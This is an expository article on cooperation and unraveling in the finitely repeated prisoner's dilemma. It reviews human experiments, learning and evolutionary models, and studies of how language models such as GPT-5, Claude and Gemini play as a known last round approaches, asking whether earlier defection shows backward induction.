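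To track both kinds of learning, Embrey and colleagues also recorded the number of the last round in which a player cooperated, plus one. For a player using a threshold strategy, this number equals τ, because the player never cooperates again after defecting.

The share of play that fits a threshold strategy is a stricter test than the two round measures. A player who keeps cooperating for two rounds after the partner defects, and then defects for good, has the same value on both measures but hasn't followed a threshold strategy.

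Both round measures are useful for a player who always plans to defect from round 5 but at first follows the plan with a probability of only 0.6. Suppose the 0.6 applies separately to each round of an eight-round game and the partner never defects first. Mean τ is then about 2.4, because the player usually defects by mistake before round 5. Last cooperation plus one averages about 7.5, because the player also cooperates by mistake from round 5 on. Once the mistakes stop, both measures are exactly 5. Mean τ has then risen by more than two rounds and the other measure has fallen by about as much, although the plan has not changed.

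A fall in last cooperation is therefore no better than a fall in τ as evidence that players have chosen earlier thresholds. The evidence becomes stronger once the two measures are nearly equal and continue to fall together.

The share of threshold play is also hard to compare between games of different lengths. In four rounds a player can produce 16 sequences of C and D, and 5 of them consist of cooperation followed only by defection. In eight rounds there are 256 sequences, and only 9 have this form. A careless player will therefore fit a threshold strategy much more often in the shorter game.

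### Payoffs, length and the first round

The five earlier experiments differed in many ways at once, so Embrey and colleagues ran a new one with 212 students at New York University. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the easy version (g = 1, l = 1.417), a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 points and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version (g = 3, l = 2.833), they got 87 and 5.

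Students played each version for either four or eight rounds, which gave four treatments: E4, E8, D4 and D8. Each student played 20 or 30 episodes of only one treatment, with a randomly chosen partner for each episode.

A longer game requires more steps of backward induction, but it also gives players more rounds in which to profit from cooperation. To separate these two effects, Embrey and colleagues used an index of how hard it is to start cooperating:

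index = l / ((H − 1) + l − g)

The index compares two strategies. One defects in every round, and the other cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Let p be the probability that the partner uses the cooperative strategy. In rescaled points, a player who also uses it earns H against a cooperative partner and −l against a constant defector. A player who always defects earns 1 + g against the cooperative partner and 0 against the constant defector. The two strategies do equally well when

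pH − (1 − p)l = p(1 + g)

and solving for p gives the index. A value near 1 means that a player must be almost certain of the partner before cooperation pays, while a value near 0 means that a small chance of a cooperative partner is enough.

The index is 1.417 / (3 + 1.417 − 1) = 0.41 for E4 and 2.833 / (7 + 2.833 − 3) = 0.41 for D8. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two treatments would have the same index. The index leaves out cooperating at first and defecting near the end, which does better against the cooperative strategy than cooperating throughout. It therefore measures the risk of starting to cooperate and doesn't identify the best round in which to stop.

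| Treatment | Index | Round-1 cooperation, episodes 1–15 | Episodes 16–30 | Mean τ, episodes 1–15 | Episodes 16–30 | Threshold play, first episode | Last episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 66% | 94% |
| D8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 50% | 65% |
| E4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 66% | 94% |
| E8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 57% | 89% |

The index explained far more of the variation between treatments than the number of steps did, although researchers have often attributed the greater cooperation in longer games to the difficulty of thinking through more steps. If that difficulty were the main reason, students should have cooperated more in round 1 of D8, where the full argument takes eight steps, than in round 1 of E4, where it takes four. The rates were the same over the first 15 episodes. In the later episodes the D8 rate was 12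 percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three sessions per treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of length.

In the five earlier experiments, too, longer games had more cooperation in round 1, but the effect of length shrank to about a third and was no longer significant when Embrey and colleagues included the index in the analysis.

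A low τ can therefore mean that cooperation was too risky to try. In D4 the index is 1, so a player choosing between these two strategies gains nothing by cooperating, even with a partner who is certain to cooperate. Most students in D4 defected in round 1, which they had reason to do without using backward induction.

### How cooperation breaks down over 30 episodes

In E8, mean τ stayed at 5.3 because two opposite changes in cooperation cancelled out. Cooperation in round 8 declined throughout. In round 7 it rose briefly and then fell steadily. In round 6 it rose further and for longer before it began to fall. In round 1 it climbed to nearly 90 percent and stayed there.

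Cooperation was thus disappearing from the last round backward while it was still becoming established in the early rounds. The decline moved back about one round every ten episodes, so 30 episodes were too few for it to reach the first round. Round-1 cooperation fell substantially in only one of the four treatments, D4.

The trend an experiment shows can depend on its length. Overall cooperation in E8 was 48 percent in episode 1, 61 percent in episode 8 and 52 percent in episode 30. Friedman and Oprea's participants played eight episodes with each set of payoffs. If Embrey and colleagues had stopped after eight, they would have seen cooperation increase and missed the decline.

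The evidence is weakest for D8, where a third of play still didn't fit a threshold strategy in the last episode. Last-round defections in D8 look like those in the other treatments, but τ still reflects a mixture of thresholds and switching back and forth between cooperation and defection.

Players who have settled on a threshold sometimes move it later rather than earlier. A player who defects from round 5 and finds that most partners would have cooperated until round 7 can earn more by waiting. Embrey and colleagues note that such players raise the average while others lower it, so the mean can stay constant while individual thresholds change, even after the stray defections have stopped.

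### Four hundred episodes

The experiment by Mao and colleagues ran for up to 400 episodes over 20 weekdays, and a day and a half of it covered about as many episodes as the longest sessions at New York University. The researchers recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 94 of them completed at least 18 of the 20 days. The 19 who dropped out had cooperated at about the same rate as the rest.

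Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player earned 1. Both g and l are therefore 1, and the index is 0.11, so cooperation was less risky than in any of the four treatments above. More than 80 percent of players cooperated in round 1 on the first day.

The first week resembled the shorter experiments, with τ still changing from day to day. The distribution of τ settled by day 7, after about 140 episodes. By then, the share of play that fitted no threshold strategy had fallen to less than 1 percent, from about 19 percent on day 1. Over the rest of the experiment, the players who did defect first did so in round 8.2 on average.

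Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 fell over each day's 20-episode session, but between the last episode of one day and the first of the next it rose by 17.2 percentage points in round 9 and 13.6 in round 10. After the first week, these rises largely cancelled the daily declines, but a researcher who saw only one of the later days could have recorded unraveling and predicted that cooperation would eventually disappear.

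Mao and colleagues attribute the end of the unraveling to the 36 players, close to 40 percent, who were conditional cooperators in at least 80 percent of their episodes after the first week. These players earned less than the others every day from the second day on. In a survey after the experiment, 38 people said they had deliberately cooperated as long as their partner did, and 33 of them were among the 36. Some said they cared about the partner's earnings or about fairness, others thought cooperation would pay in the long run, and some gave no reason. A τ of 11 therefore came from people with different motives, several of which are unrelated to whether a person understands the argument from the last round.

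Data from the first day alone would have overestimated the number of players who consistently cooperate to the end, because many did so at first and changed later. One player described being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds and seeing their daily pay drop. They began defecting in the last round, then moved to the ninth and finally to the eighth. Backward induction proceeds in the same order, but the player said they changed because of their experience with partners.

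It's uncertain how far the stability extends to other settings. The players knew the experiment would last for weeks and could have worked out that they would meet the same people again, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. Simulations don't settle the question. Cooperation was still declining slowly after 1,000 episodes in the simulations Embrey and colleagues ran for E8, but it levelled off in Mao and colleagues' simulations when 40 percent of players never defected first.

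### What players expect of their partners

Andreoni and Miller designed their experiment to test a theory of reputation that David Kreps and colleagues published in 1982. According to the theory, a selfish player may cooperate for most of a game if there is some chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator, because defecting early would reveal the player's selfishness and lose the partner's cooperation.

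To vary that chance, Andreoni and Miller sometimes replaced the human partner with a computer that cooperated first and then copied the player's previous move. The probability of meeting the computer was 50 percent in one version and 0.1 percent in another, and people cooperated more when it was 50 percent. They cooperated least in a version with 200 single rounds against changing partners, where nobody could build a reputation, though some still cooperated. Backward induction from the last round to the first took the same number of steps at either probability, so the difference in cooperation came from what players believed about their partners.

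In an experiment by Kagel and McGee, which Embrey and colleagues summarise, teams of two made joint choices and discussed them in writing. Teams defected earlier than individuals, and cooperation between them unraveled faster. Their messages showed that they tried to predict when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, without considering that the opponents might be doing the same. Each team thus reasoned only one step back at a time from its latest guess about the other side.

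Experience in a different game can also change how much people cooperate. In *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Cheng and Zhao (2025) had people play both a continuous version, where they could change their choice at any moment, and one with separate rounds. People who played the continuous version first cooperated significantly more in the separate rounds. Playing the separate rounds first did not reduce cooperation in the continuous version.

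Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they expected the partner to do. The answers were mostly accurate, and in games of known length players anticipated how the partner's behaviour would change as the game went on. An earlier version of the paper reports that players were slightly too optimistic about the partner's cooperation toward the end of these games. Beliefs about the partner's strategy varied widely among players, who generally chose strategies that made sense given their own beliefs. Two people who reason equally well can therefore have different values of τ because they expect different behaviour from their partners.

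## Whether earlier defection implies backward induction

Jung and colleagues propose that if τ moves to earlier rounds over the episodes and settles there, this would suggest that language-model agents have learned backward induction. Some people whose τ fell in this way said they were doing something simpler, such as trying to defect one round before their partners. Whether the inference is sound depends first on what "learned backward induction" means.

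### Four meanings of "learned backward induction"

A language model's training data very likely included the backward-induction argument, since textbooks and encyclopedias explain it. The model can then give the answer, that both players should defect in every round, without working through the steps. An agent that recalls the answer this way learned it before the first episode.

An agent may instead learn during the episodes that nobody can punish a defection in round 10. It can then defect in the last round without thinking about round 9.

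A third possibility is best response to experience. The agent works out which plan would have earned the most against its past partners and follows that plan in the next episode. It takes the partners' behaviour as given, without modelling how they reason.

Finally, the agent may carry out the recursion itself. It works out the best choice in the last round, uses that result to work out the best choice in the round before, and continues back to round 1.

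These four kinds of learning lead to different values of τ. The table assumes ten rounds and partners who mostly cooperate at first.

| Meaning | What the agent does | Expected course of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the textbook answer | Repeats a conclusion it already knew | 1 from the first episode, if the agent acts on the answer |
| Learning to defect in the last round | Notices that nobody can retaliate after round 10 | Falls from 11 to 10 and stays there |
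| Best response to experience | Picks the plan that would have earned most against past partners | Falls a round at a time as partners defect sooner, and can rise again |
| Carrying out the recursion | Works out round 10, then round 9, and so on | 1 at once if the agent expects partners to do the same, otherwise later |

If the first defection moves slowly from round 10 to 9 to 8, the most natural explanation is that the agent is best responding to its experience. An agent that can do backward induction doesn't need practice to extend the reasoning from one round to the one before it. It might still move slowly if it doubted at first that its partners could do the same, and became convinced over successive episodes. But then it would be learning about its partners, and would have been capable of backward induction all along.

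To conclude from a falling τ that an agent has learned to carry out the recursion, one needs five premises:

1. The agent knows how many rounds the game has.
2. In each episode the agent cooperates for a while and then defects for good.
3. The shift reflects the agent's own plans and not retaliation against partners who defect sooner.
4. Experience of earlier episodes causes the shift.
5. Backward reasoning explains the shift better than anything else does.

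### Knowing the last round

An agent can't reason back from a last round that it doesn't know about. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every prisoner's dilemma lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave the models the current round number and not the total. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the prediction of backward induction. The second version withdrew the comparison, because conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players don't know when the game will end.

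The prompt that Jung and colleagues used states that the game will last exactly H rounds, so an agent can tell that round 10 is different from the others. To defect in round 9 for the reason given in the argument, the agent must also believe that its partner knows the length, and the prompt doesn't mention what the partner knows. A model could reasonably assume that both players have the same instructions. A model that doesn't assume this has no reason to expect a defection in round 10 until it has seen partners defect there. If it then started defecting in round 9, it would be responding to experience.

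### Cooperating and then defecting

If an agent switches back and forth between cooperation and defection, its first defection doesn't mark the start of a planned final phase. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that such switching occurred in their experiment. More frequent random defections can also lower mean τ without any planning, as the earlier calculation showed.

People also played erratically at first, but economists could still interpret their later shifts because most players had settled on threshold strategies by then. Researchers can apply the same standard to language models and rely on τ only once most play fits a threshold strategy. Embrey and colleagues note that the best response to a threshold strategy is another threshold strategy, so players who adapt to one another will tend to keep using them.

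This reply supports the premise for agents whose play does stabilize, but it also makes threshold play weaker evidence of backward induction, because a player who merely adapts to past partners will also cooperate and then defect.

### Retaliation within and between episodes

One early defector can lower the τ of every agent that retaliates. Counting only the agents that defect first removes this effect within an episode, but an agent can also retaliate in the next episode for a defection in the previous one.

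Suppose an agent cooperates throughout episode 1, its partner defects in round 10, and the agent then defects in round 9 of episode 2 against a new partner. It may expect the new partner to defect in round 10 and want to act sooner, or it may be punishing the group for what one member did. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, agents couldn't recognise earlier partners, so any punishment carried over from a previous episode had to fall on whoever they were paired with next.

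An agent with a grievance would probably defect before round 9, perhaps in round 1, because it has no reason to wait. An agent that wants to get ahead of a last-round defection, however, gains by cooperating for the first eight rounds. A shift confined to the last few rounds is therefore better evidence of prediction than a rise in defection throughout the game, though it doesn't show whether the agent based its prediction on reasoning or on what earlier partners did.

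### What a language model can learn between episodes

People remember earlier games, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays, so anything it carries over from earlier episodes has to be in the prompt. The experiments in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) began each game with the original weights and prompt, so the models could learn only within a game. If τ fell from the first of these games to the last, experience from earlier games could not be the cause.

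Jung and colleagues did include earlier episodes in the prompt, but they describe them in two ways. Their main text mentions anonymous totals of past cooperation and defection, while the prompt in their appendix lists past games round by round, with both players' choices.

The meaning of a falling τ depends on which description is right. From totals alone, an agent could learn that 10 percent of choices were defections, but not that they all came in round 10, so it could not work out which threshold would have earned the most. A steady shift from round 10 to 9 to 8 would then be hard to explain as a best response to experience, and reasoning about the partner would be a more likely cause. With round-by-round records, the agent could look up when each partner had defected.

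The record also grows with every episode, and a longer record can reduce cooperation even in a game without a known end. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt said that another round was very likely after each one, with a chance such as 99 percent, so the agents had no known last round to reason back from. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the prompt showed more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two past rounds in the prompt and 20.6 percent with 80. Several other models kept cooperating in that game regardless of how many past rounds they could see.

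To test whether the amount of text caused the drop in cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real history with an invented one full of cooperation. Much of the lost cooperation returned, so the history's content mattered more than its length. They suggest that an occasional defection provokes another in return, and that both stay in the visible history for many rounds and discourage the agents from cooperating again.

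The same process could lower τ in games of known length. Last-round defections from earlier episodes would accumulate in the prompt, and an agent that saw more of them might defect more often in general. The agent's experience would have caused the shift, as the fourth premise requires, but the agent would not have reasoned about the last round. This process should also raise defection in the early rounds, so a shift limited to the final rounds is again more informative.

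Liu and colleagues also found that the decline in cooperation was often smaller when the models chose without writing out their reasoning. Explicit reasoning can therefore contribute to a loss of cooperation even where backward induction is impossible. Earlier defection by a reasoning model than by one that answers directly is not enough to show that the reasoning model worked backward from the last round.

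### Counting past partners

The first four premises are that the agent knows there are ten rounds, cooperates and then defects, acts on its own plan, and changes that plan because of what happened in earlier episodes. Even if all four hold, there is a simple alternative to backward reasoning that would also explain earlier defection.

In this example, a share q of partners never defect first, and the rest defect from round 10. If the player defects before they do, both kinds of partner retaliate for the rest of the game. The table shows how many points the player earns under each of four plans, with the usual scoring of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

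| Player's plan | Partner never defects first | Partner defects from round 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defect first | 30 | 27 | 27 + 3q |
| Defect from round 10 | 32 | 28 | 28 + 4q |
| Defect from round 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect from round 8 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

Defecting from round 10 beats never defecting first, whatever q is. It beats defecting from round 9 only if 28 + 4q is more than 30, that is, if q is above one half.

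A player can follow this rule by keeping a tally. If six of the last ten partners cooperated to the end, the player waits until round 10 to defect, which earns 30.4 points on average. If only four did, waiting would earn 29.6, so the player defects in round 9 instead and earns 30. The player never asks why partners defect in round 10 or what they expect in return.

Other players who keep a tally will make the same move. Once everyone except the conditional cooperators defects from round 9, a player can earn 28 points against any partner by defecting from round 8. The best alternative is to wait until round 10, which earns 32 against a conditional cooperator and 25 against anyone else. Moving to round 8 is better if

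28 > 32q + 25(1 − q)

which holds when q is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. More generally, if the others defect from round k, where k is less than 10, moving to round k − 1 pays as long as q is below 3 / (25 − 2k). The limits for each step are as follows.

| Others defect from round | Player moves to round | Share of conditional cooperators must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50% |
| 9 | 8 | 43% |
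| 8 | 7 | 33% |
| 7 | 6 | 27% |
| 6 | 5 | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 18% |
| 3 | 2 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 14% |

In a group with no conditional cooperators, players who only count will move their first defection earlier, one round at a time, until they all defect from round 1. Their τ passes through the same values, in the same order, as the steps of backward induction. If 40 percent of the group are conditional cooperators, the others move their first defection only as early as round 8. They would then earn more by waiting until round 10 again, so τ stops falling and may rise.

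The table assumes that all players who count have the same threshold and move together. Real players differ and make mistakes, and researchers have simulated the effects.

### Unraveling in learning models

The learning model that Embrey and colleagues fitted to each participant works much like the tally. A simulated player starts with a weight for each strategy a partner might use, which includes all the thresholds and two versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's previous move. After each episode, the player multiplies the old weights by a number between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the weight of the strategy that best fits what the partner did. If several strategies fit equally well, the player divides the 1 among them. Only the last partner counts if the multiplier is 0, and all past partners count equally if it is 1.

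The player then calculates what each strategy would earn on average against partners with these weights. The player is more likely to choose a strategy that earns more, and sometimes makes a mistake in carrying it out. The weights describe what partners do, and the model does not represent how partners reason or what they believe about the player.

Even so, the simulations reproduced the rise in early cooperation and the fall in late cooperation that people had shown in the eight-round game with easy payoffs. In the other three versions of the game, simulated cooperation soon dropped below 10 percent.

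Embrey and colleagues also gave the difficult payoffs to simulated players fitted to the easy eight-round game. The players kept their initial beliefs, their way of learning and their error rates, but their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 episodes. With the easy payoffs, cooperation in round 1 could stay above 80 percent for much longer. The speed of unraveling is a poor measure of reasoning ability because the same learners can unravel quickly or slowly depending on the payoffs.

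Mao and colleagues used smoothed fictitious play, a model in which agents count the strategies of all their past partners and usually choose whatever would earn the most against them. They simulated 100 agents for 400 ten-round episodes. Without conditional cooperators, the agents moved together from a threshold of 10 down to 1, slowing as they approached 1. When 40 percent of the agents were conditional cooperators, most of the others settled on thresholds of 8, 9 or 10 and stayed there for at least 4,000 episodes.

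Mao and colleagues varied this percentage and found a tipping point near 10 percent, below which the other agents ended up defecting from round 1. The payoffs in their experiment (7, 5, 3 and 1) imply the same figure. If a fraction q of the agents are conditional cooperators and everyone else defects from round 1, always defecting earns 30 + 4q points on average, while cooperating until round 10 earns 28 + 24q. The two are equal when q is 0.1.

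These simulations show that cooperation in a group can unravel completely without any member carrying out backward induction. They don't prove that people count instead of reasoning. The model by Mao and colleagues failed to reproduce the jump in late-round cooperation at the start of each new day, so it leaves out something about how people behave.

### Unraveling without any learning

In the evolutionary model by Lindgren and Verendel, individual players don't even learn. Each strategy makes up some share of a very large population, and its share grows if it earns more than the average:

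rate of change of x = x(s − S − e) + e/n

Here x is the strategy's share, s is its average score, S is the population's average score, and n is the number of strategies. The small mutation rate e keeps every strategy present at a low level.

In one simulation, the whole population initially cooperated in all ten rounds. Players who defected in round 10 earned slightly more, so their strategy spread. Once it was common, defecting from round 9 earned more, and defection kept starting earlier until nearly everyone defected from round 1. Lindgren and Verendel remark that these transitions resemble backward induction, although every strategy in the simulation is a fixed rule.

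Adding two further kinds of strategy allowed cooperation to return. Some players cooperated for the first two rounds whatever the partner did, while others opened with defection but switched to cooperation if the partner opened that way. In a population of defectors, players of the second kind earn as much as those who always defect, so they can become common by chance. Players of the first kind then do well, and cooperation revives for a while before it unravels again. A group's τ can therefore fall and rise repeatedly without any player learning or forgetting backward induction.

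### Backward induction by a population

Someone who accepts all this could still defend the fifth premise by arguing that the group is doing backward induction slowly. Each time the players start defecting in an earlier round, they abandon the latest threshold still in use, and the recursion rules out strategies in the same order. Enough moves of one round at a time lead to the same result as the full argument. Lindgren and Verendel cite Binmore's distinction between reaching an equilibrium through reasoning inside each player and reaching it through selection in a population.

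This is a fair description of the group. It also explains why economists found the pattern in people so striking, since the group behaves as theory predicts without anyone having to follow the theory. But Jung and colleagues want to know what the agents have learned, and the group's behaviour doesn't settle that. An agent that has only kept a record of how its partners behaved would return to late defection after meeting enough cooperative strangers, and it would have no record to consult in its first game of a different length. Backward induction gives an answer for a game of any length, including the first one the agent plays.

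Backward reasoning becomes a better explanation when an agent defects earlier than its past games justify. Suppose eight of ten past partners cooperated to the end and the other two defected in round 10. Against such partners, defecting from round 10 earns 31.2 points on average, while defecting from round 9 earns 30. An agent that still defects from round 9 may have worked out that its partners are about to defect sooner, although a random error would look the same in a single episode. Experiments can separate these possibilities by controlling what partners do and what the agent sees.

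Even a model's written argument for defecting may not involve the last round. In their 30-round games against programmed partners, Jung and colleagues found that the reasoning model Qwen3 often compared the payoffs of a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is more for any p, so the model defected. It made this calculation in round 3 in one case and in round 14 in another.

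The calculation is correct for one round, but it ignores how the partner will respond in the next. If an agent reasons this way only in some rounds, τ is the first round in which it happens to do so. If it reasoned this way more often as its record grew, τ would fall over the episodes, and each reasoning trace would contain a clear strategic argument that was not backward induction.

### Why an unchanged τ does not show inability

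A τ that stays the same also doesn't show that an agent can't do backward induction, since the agent may have good reason to keep cooperating until late in every game.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that uncertainty about the other player can provide such a reason. Suppose a player understands the whole argument but believes that a share q of partners are conditional cooperators and the others defect from round 1. With the usual points, always defecting earns 10 + 4q on average. Cooperating until round 10 and then defecting, or defecting sooner if the partner does, earns 9 + 23q. The second plan earns more if q exceeds 1/19, so the player should cooperate in round 1 even if only 6 percent of partners are conditional cooperators.

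The other selfish players can do the same calculation and protect their reputations by cooperating for a while. Partners are then more likely to cooperate in the early rounds, whatever their motives, which makes cooperating even more attractive. Towards the end, selfish players defect because few rounds remain in which they can benefit from a good reputation. If their beliefs stay the same from one episode to the next, so does their τ.

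Embrey and colleagues note that the theory describes a single game, whereas their participants seemed to revise their expectations considerably between episodes. They also found that removing the most cooperative people from their simulations had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unraveled. Mao and colleagues found a much larger effect, but their conditional cooperators never changed and could make up 40 percent or more of the simulated group.

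Another explanation is that players are content to get close to the best possible result, a case Roy Radner studied. With the usual points, defecting one round before the partner gains only 2 points. For players who cooperate until round 10, this raises the total from 28 to 30, which they may not think is worth the trouble. In a game of 100 rounds, the gain would still be 2 points, out of nearly 300.

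Embrey and colleagues found some support for this idea in their easy eight-round game. By their estimates, thresholds of 7 or 8 earned the most in the first episode and thresholds of 5 or 6 in the last. Some of the most popular strategies earned slightly less than these. In the difficult version, where cooperation fell faster, always defecting earned the most throughout, and earnings varied much more between strategies.

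The loss from cooperating depends on when it is measured. In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) proposed a stricter condition than Radner's by measuring the loss at each choice instead of at the start of the game. A player might ignore the 2 points in round 1 when comparing them with all the points still available, but would probably defect in round 10, when at most 5 points remain. This player could have a τ of 10 in every episode and still be able to explain the theoretical case for defecting from round 1.

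An agent may also value cooperation for its own sake, or care about the partner's points. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that some models still cooperated in the last of ten rounds and mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning. The paper does not establish whether these models saw the advantage of defecting and rejected it, or never applied backward induction. Both explanations are compatible with a τ of 11 in every episode.

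The number of episodes matters too. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that simulated populations could seem to settle while some cooperation survived for a long time before defectors took over. A researcher who stopped during such a period would see a stable τ and could easily mistake it for the final value.

Other agents defect in every round from the start of the first episode, so their τ can't move any earlier. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes models that decide to defect in each round separately, regardless of what the partner does or how many rounds remain. An agent would produce the same record if it had carried out the full backward induction and expected its partners to do the same, or if it had remembered the answer from a textbook.

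## How language models play as a known last round approaches

A language model playing its first game has no earlier games to learn from. Researchers usually report how often models cooperate in each round of this first game. These rates can show whether cooperation drops near the end, but they aren't enough to calculate τ because it depends on the order of choices within each game.

### Exactly ten rounds or at least ten

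Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested whether knowing the last round affects how a model plays. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B each played one game against every other model and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 15 games. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each choice, the model received the rules, the full history and the current round number, and it had to answer with a single letter. One version of the prompt gave the length as 10 rounds and the other as at least 10 rounds.

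When told the game would last "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last "10 rounds", GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth against every partner, while the other four models never defected. τ is therefore exactly 10 for GPT-5 and 11 for the others. The two prompts differed only in the words "at least", and the researchers had chosen settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so knowing which round was last almost certainly caused GPT-5's defection.

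Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the five models applies backward induction. The results don't settle this for GPT-5, which defected only in round 10, because a model that understood the whole argument could have done the same. That was the best plan against four of its five partners, and it earned 32 points against each of them. In a separate test, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always defected after a partner had exploited them, so GPT-5 would have earned only 30 points against them by defecting in round 9 as well. Llama still cooperated about a quarter of the time, so GPT-5 would have earned 31 against it. GPT-5 would have gained by starting in round 9 only against its own copy, with 30 points instead of 28, and the prompt didn't reveal who the partner was.

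The other four models cooperated even in round 10, so they didn't take the first step of backward induction. Defecting in that round earns more whatever the partner does, so doubts about the partner can't explain why they cooperated. Two further tests help narrow down the reasons. In one, the models played a single-round game whose prompt ruled out any further interaction. In the other, they played a repeated game with no stated end, and the prompt included the sentence "Maximize your own number of points." The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials, counting only the opening move in the repeated game.

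| Model | τ with exactly ten rounds | Cooperated in the single-round game | Opened with cooperation when told to maximise its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Claude and GPT-4o defected in every one-round trial but cooperated in round 10 of the longer game, where a player who wants points faces the same choice. Perhaps they didn't work out from "10 rounds" and "Round 10" that no more rounds would follow, or nine rounds of mutual cooperation led them to keep cooperating. Llama cooperated in all 50 one-round trials, so we can't infer from its τ of 11 whether it noticed the last round.

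The instruction to maximise points had a much larger effect than a known last round. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never defected in the ten-round games, but they defected at the first opportunity when given this instruction in a game with no known last round. Pal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected in every round once it was told that the game had even a very small chance of ending after each round. An agent can thus have a τ of 1 in a game with no known last round from which to reason backward.

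### Cooperation by round in 25 models

Felipe Affonso ran a much larger experiment, with 25 models from seven developers, for *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The prompts gave both the total number of rounds and the current one, as in "round 1 of 10". He drew new letters to label the options in each game so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for cooperation.

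The published results give cooperation by round, not τ. They also combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with other cooperation games, including public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. The table shows the percentage of games in which selected models cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
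| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 100 percent in round 1 to 56.9 percent in round 10, but most of this decline probably has nothing to do with the end of the game. All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against simple fixed-rule programs, many of which defect. Of the 13 programs for the prisoner's dilemma, three open with defection and one chooses at random. If the rest open with cooperation, a model that copies its partner's last move would defect in about 27 percent of second rounds, close to the 29 percent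 in which Claude Opus 4.6 defected.

Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner had defected. At these rates, it would cooperate in 57 percent of round 10 games if 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round 9. Its behaviour is therefore consistent with cooperating to the end with nearly every cooperative partner. Its cooperation rate rose by one game out of 72 between rounds 9 and 10, so there is no sign that it treated the last round differently.

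Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 but in none in round 10, the last round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating entirely or almost entirely in the last round. Each of these models played each game against each opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 33 games to none is far too large to be chance.

We can't tell how often Gemini 3 Pro had a τ of 10. It defected in the first round of 8 games, so τ was 1 in those, and τ was never 11, because the model always defected in the last round. At most, τ was 10 in the 33 games where the model cooperated in round 9, but it may have defected earlier in some or all of those and then returned to cooperation. GPT-5 Nano defected in round 1 in about 98 percent of games, so its τ was almost always 1.

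Results from one model may not hold for its successor. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation over all rounds fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The newest models that Affonso tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given these changes, there is little reason to expect later models to play the same way.

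### What a drop in round 10 can show

Defecting only in round 10 is the first step of backward induction. A model that took the second step would also defect in round 9, but the table shows no sign of this. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated equally often in rounds 8 and 9, and GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell by only 3 points between those rounds before dropping by 46 in round 10.

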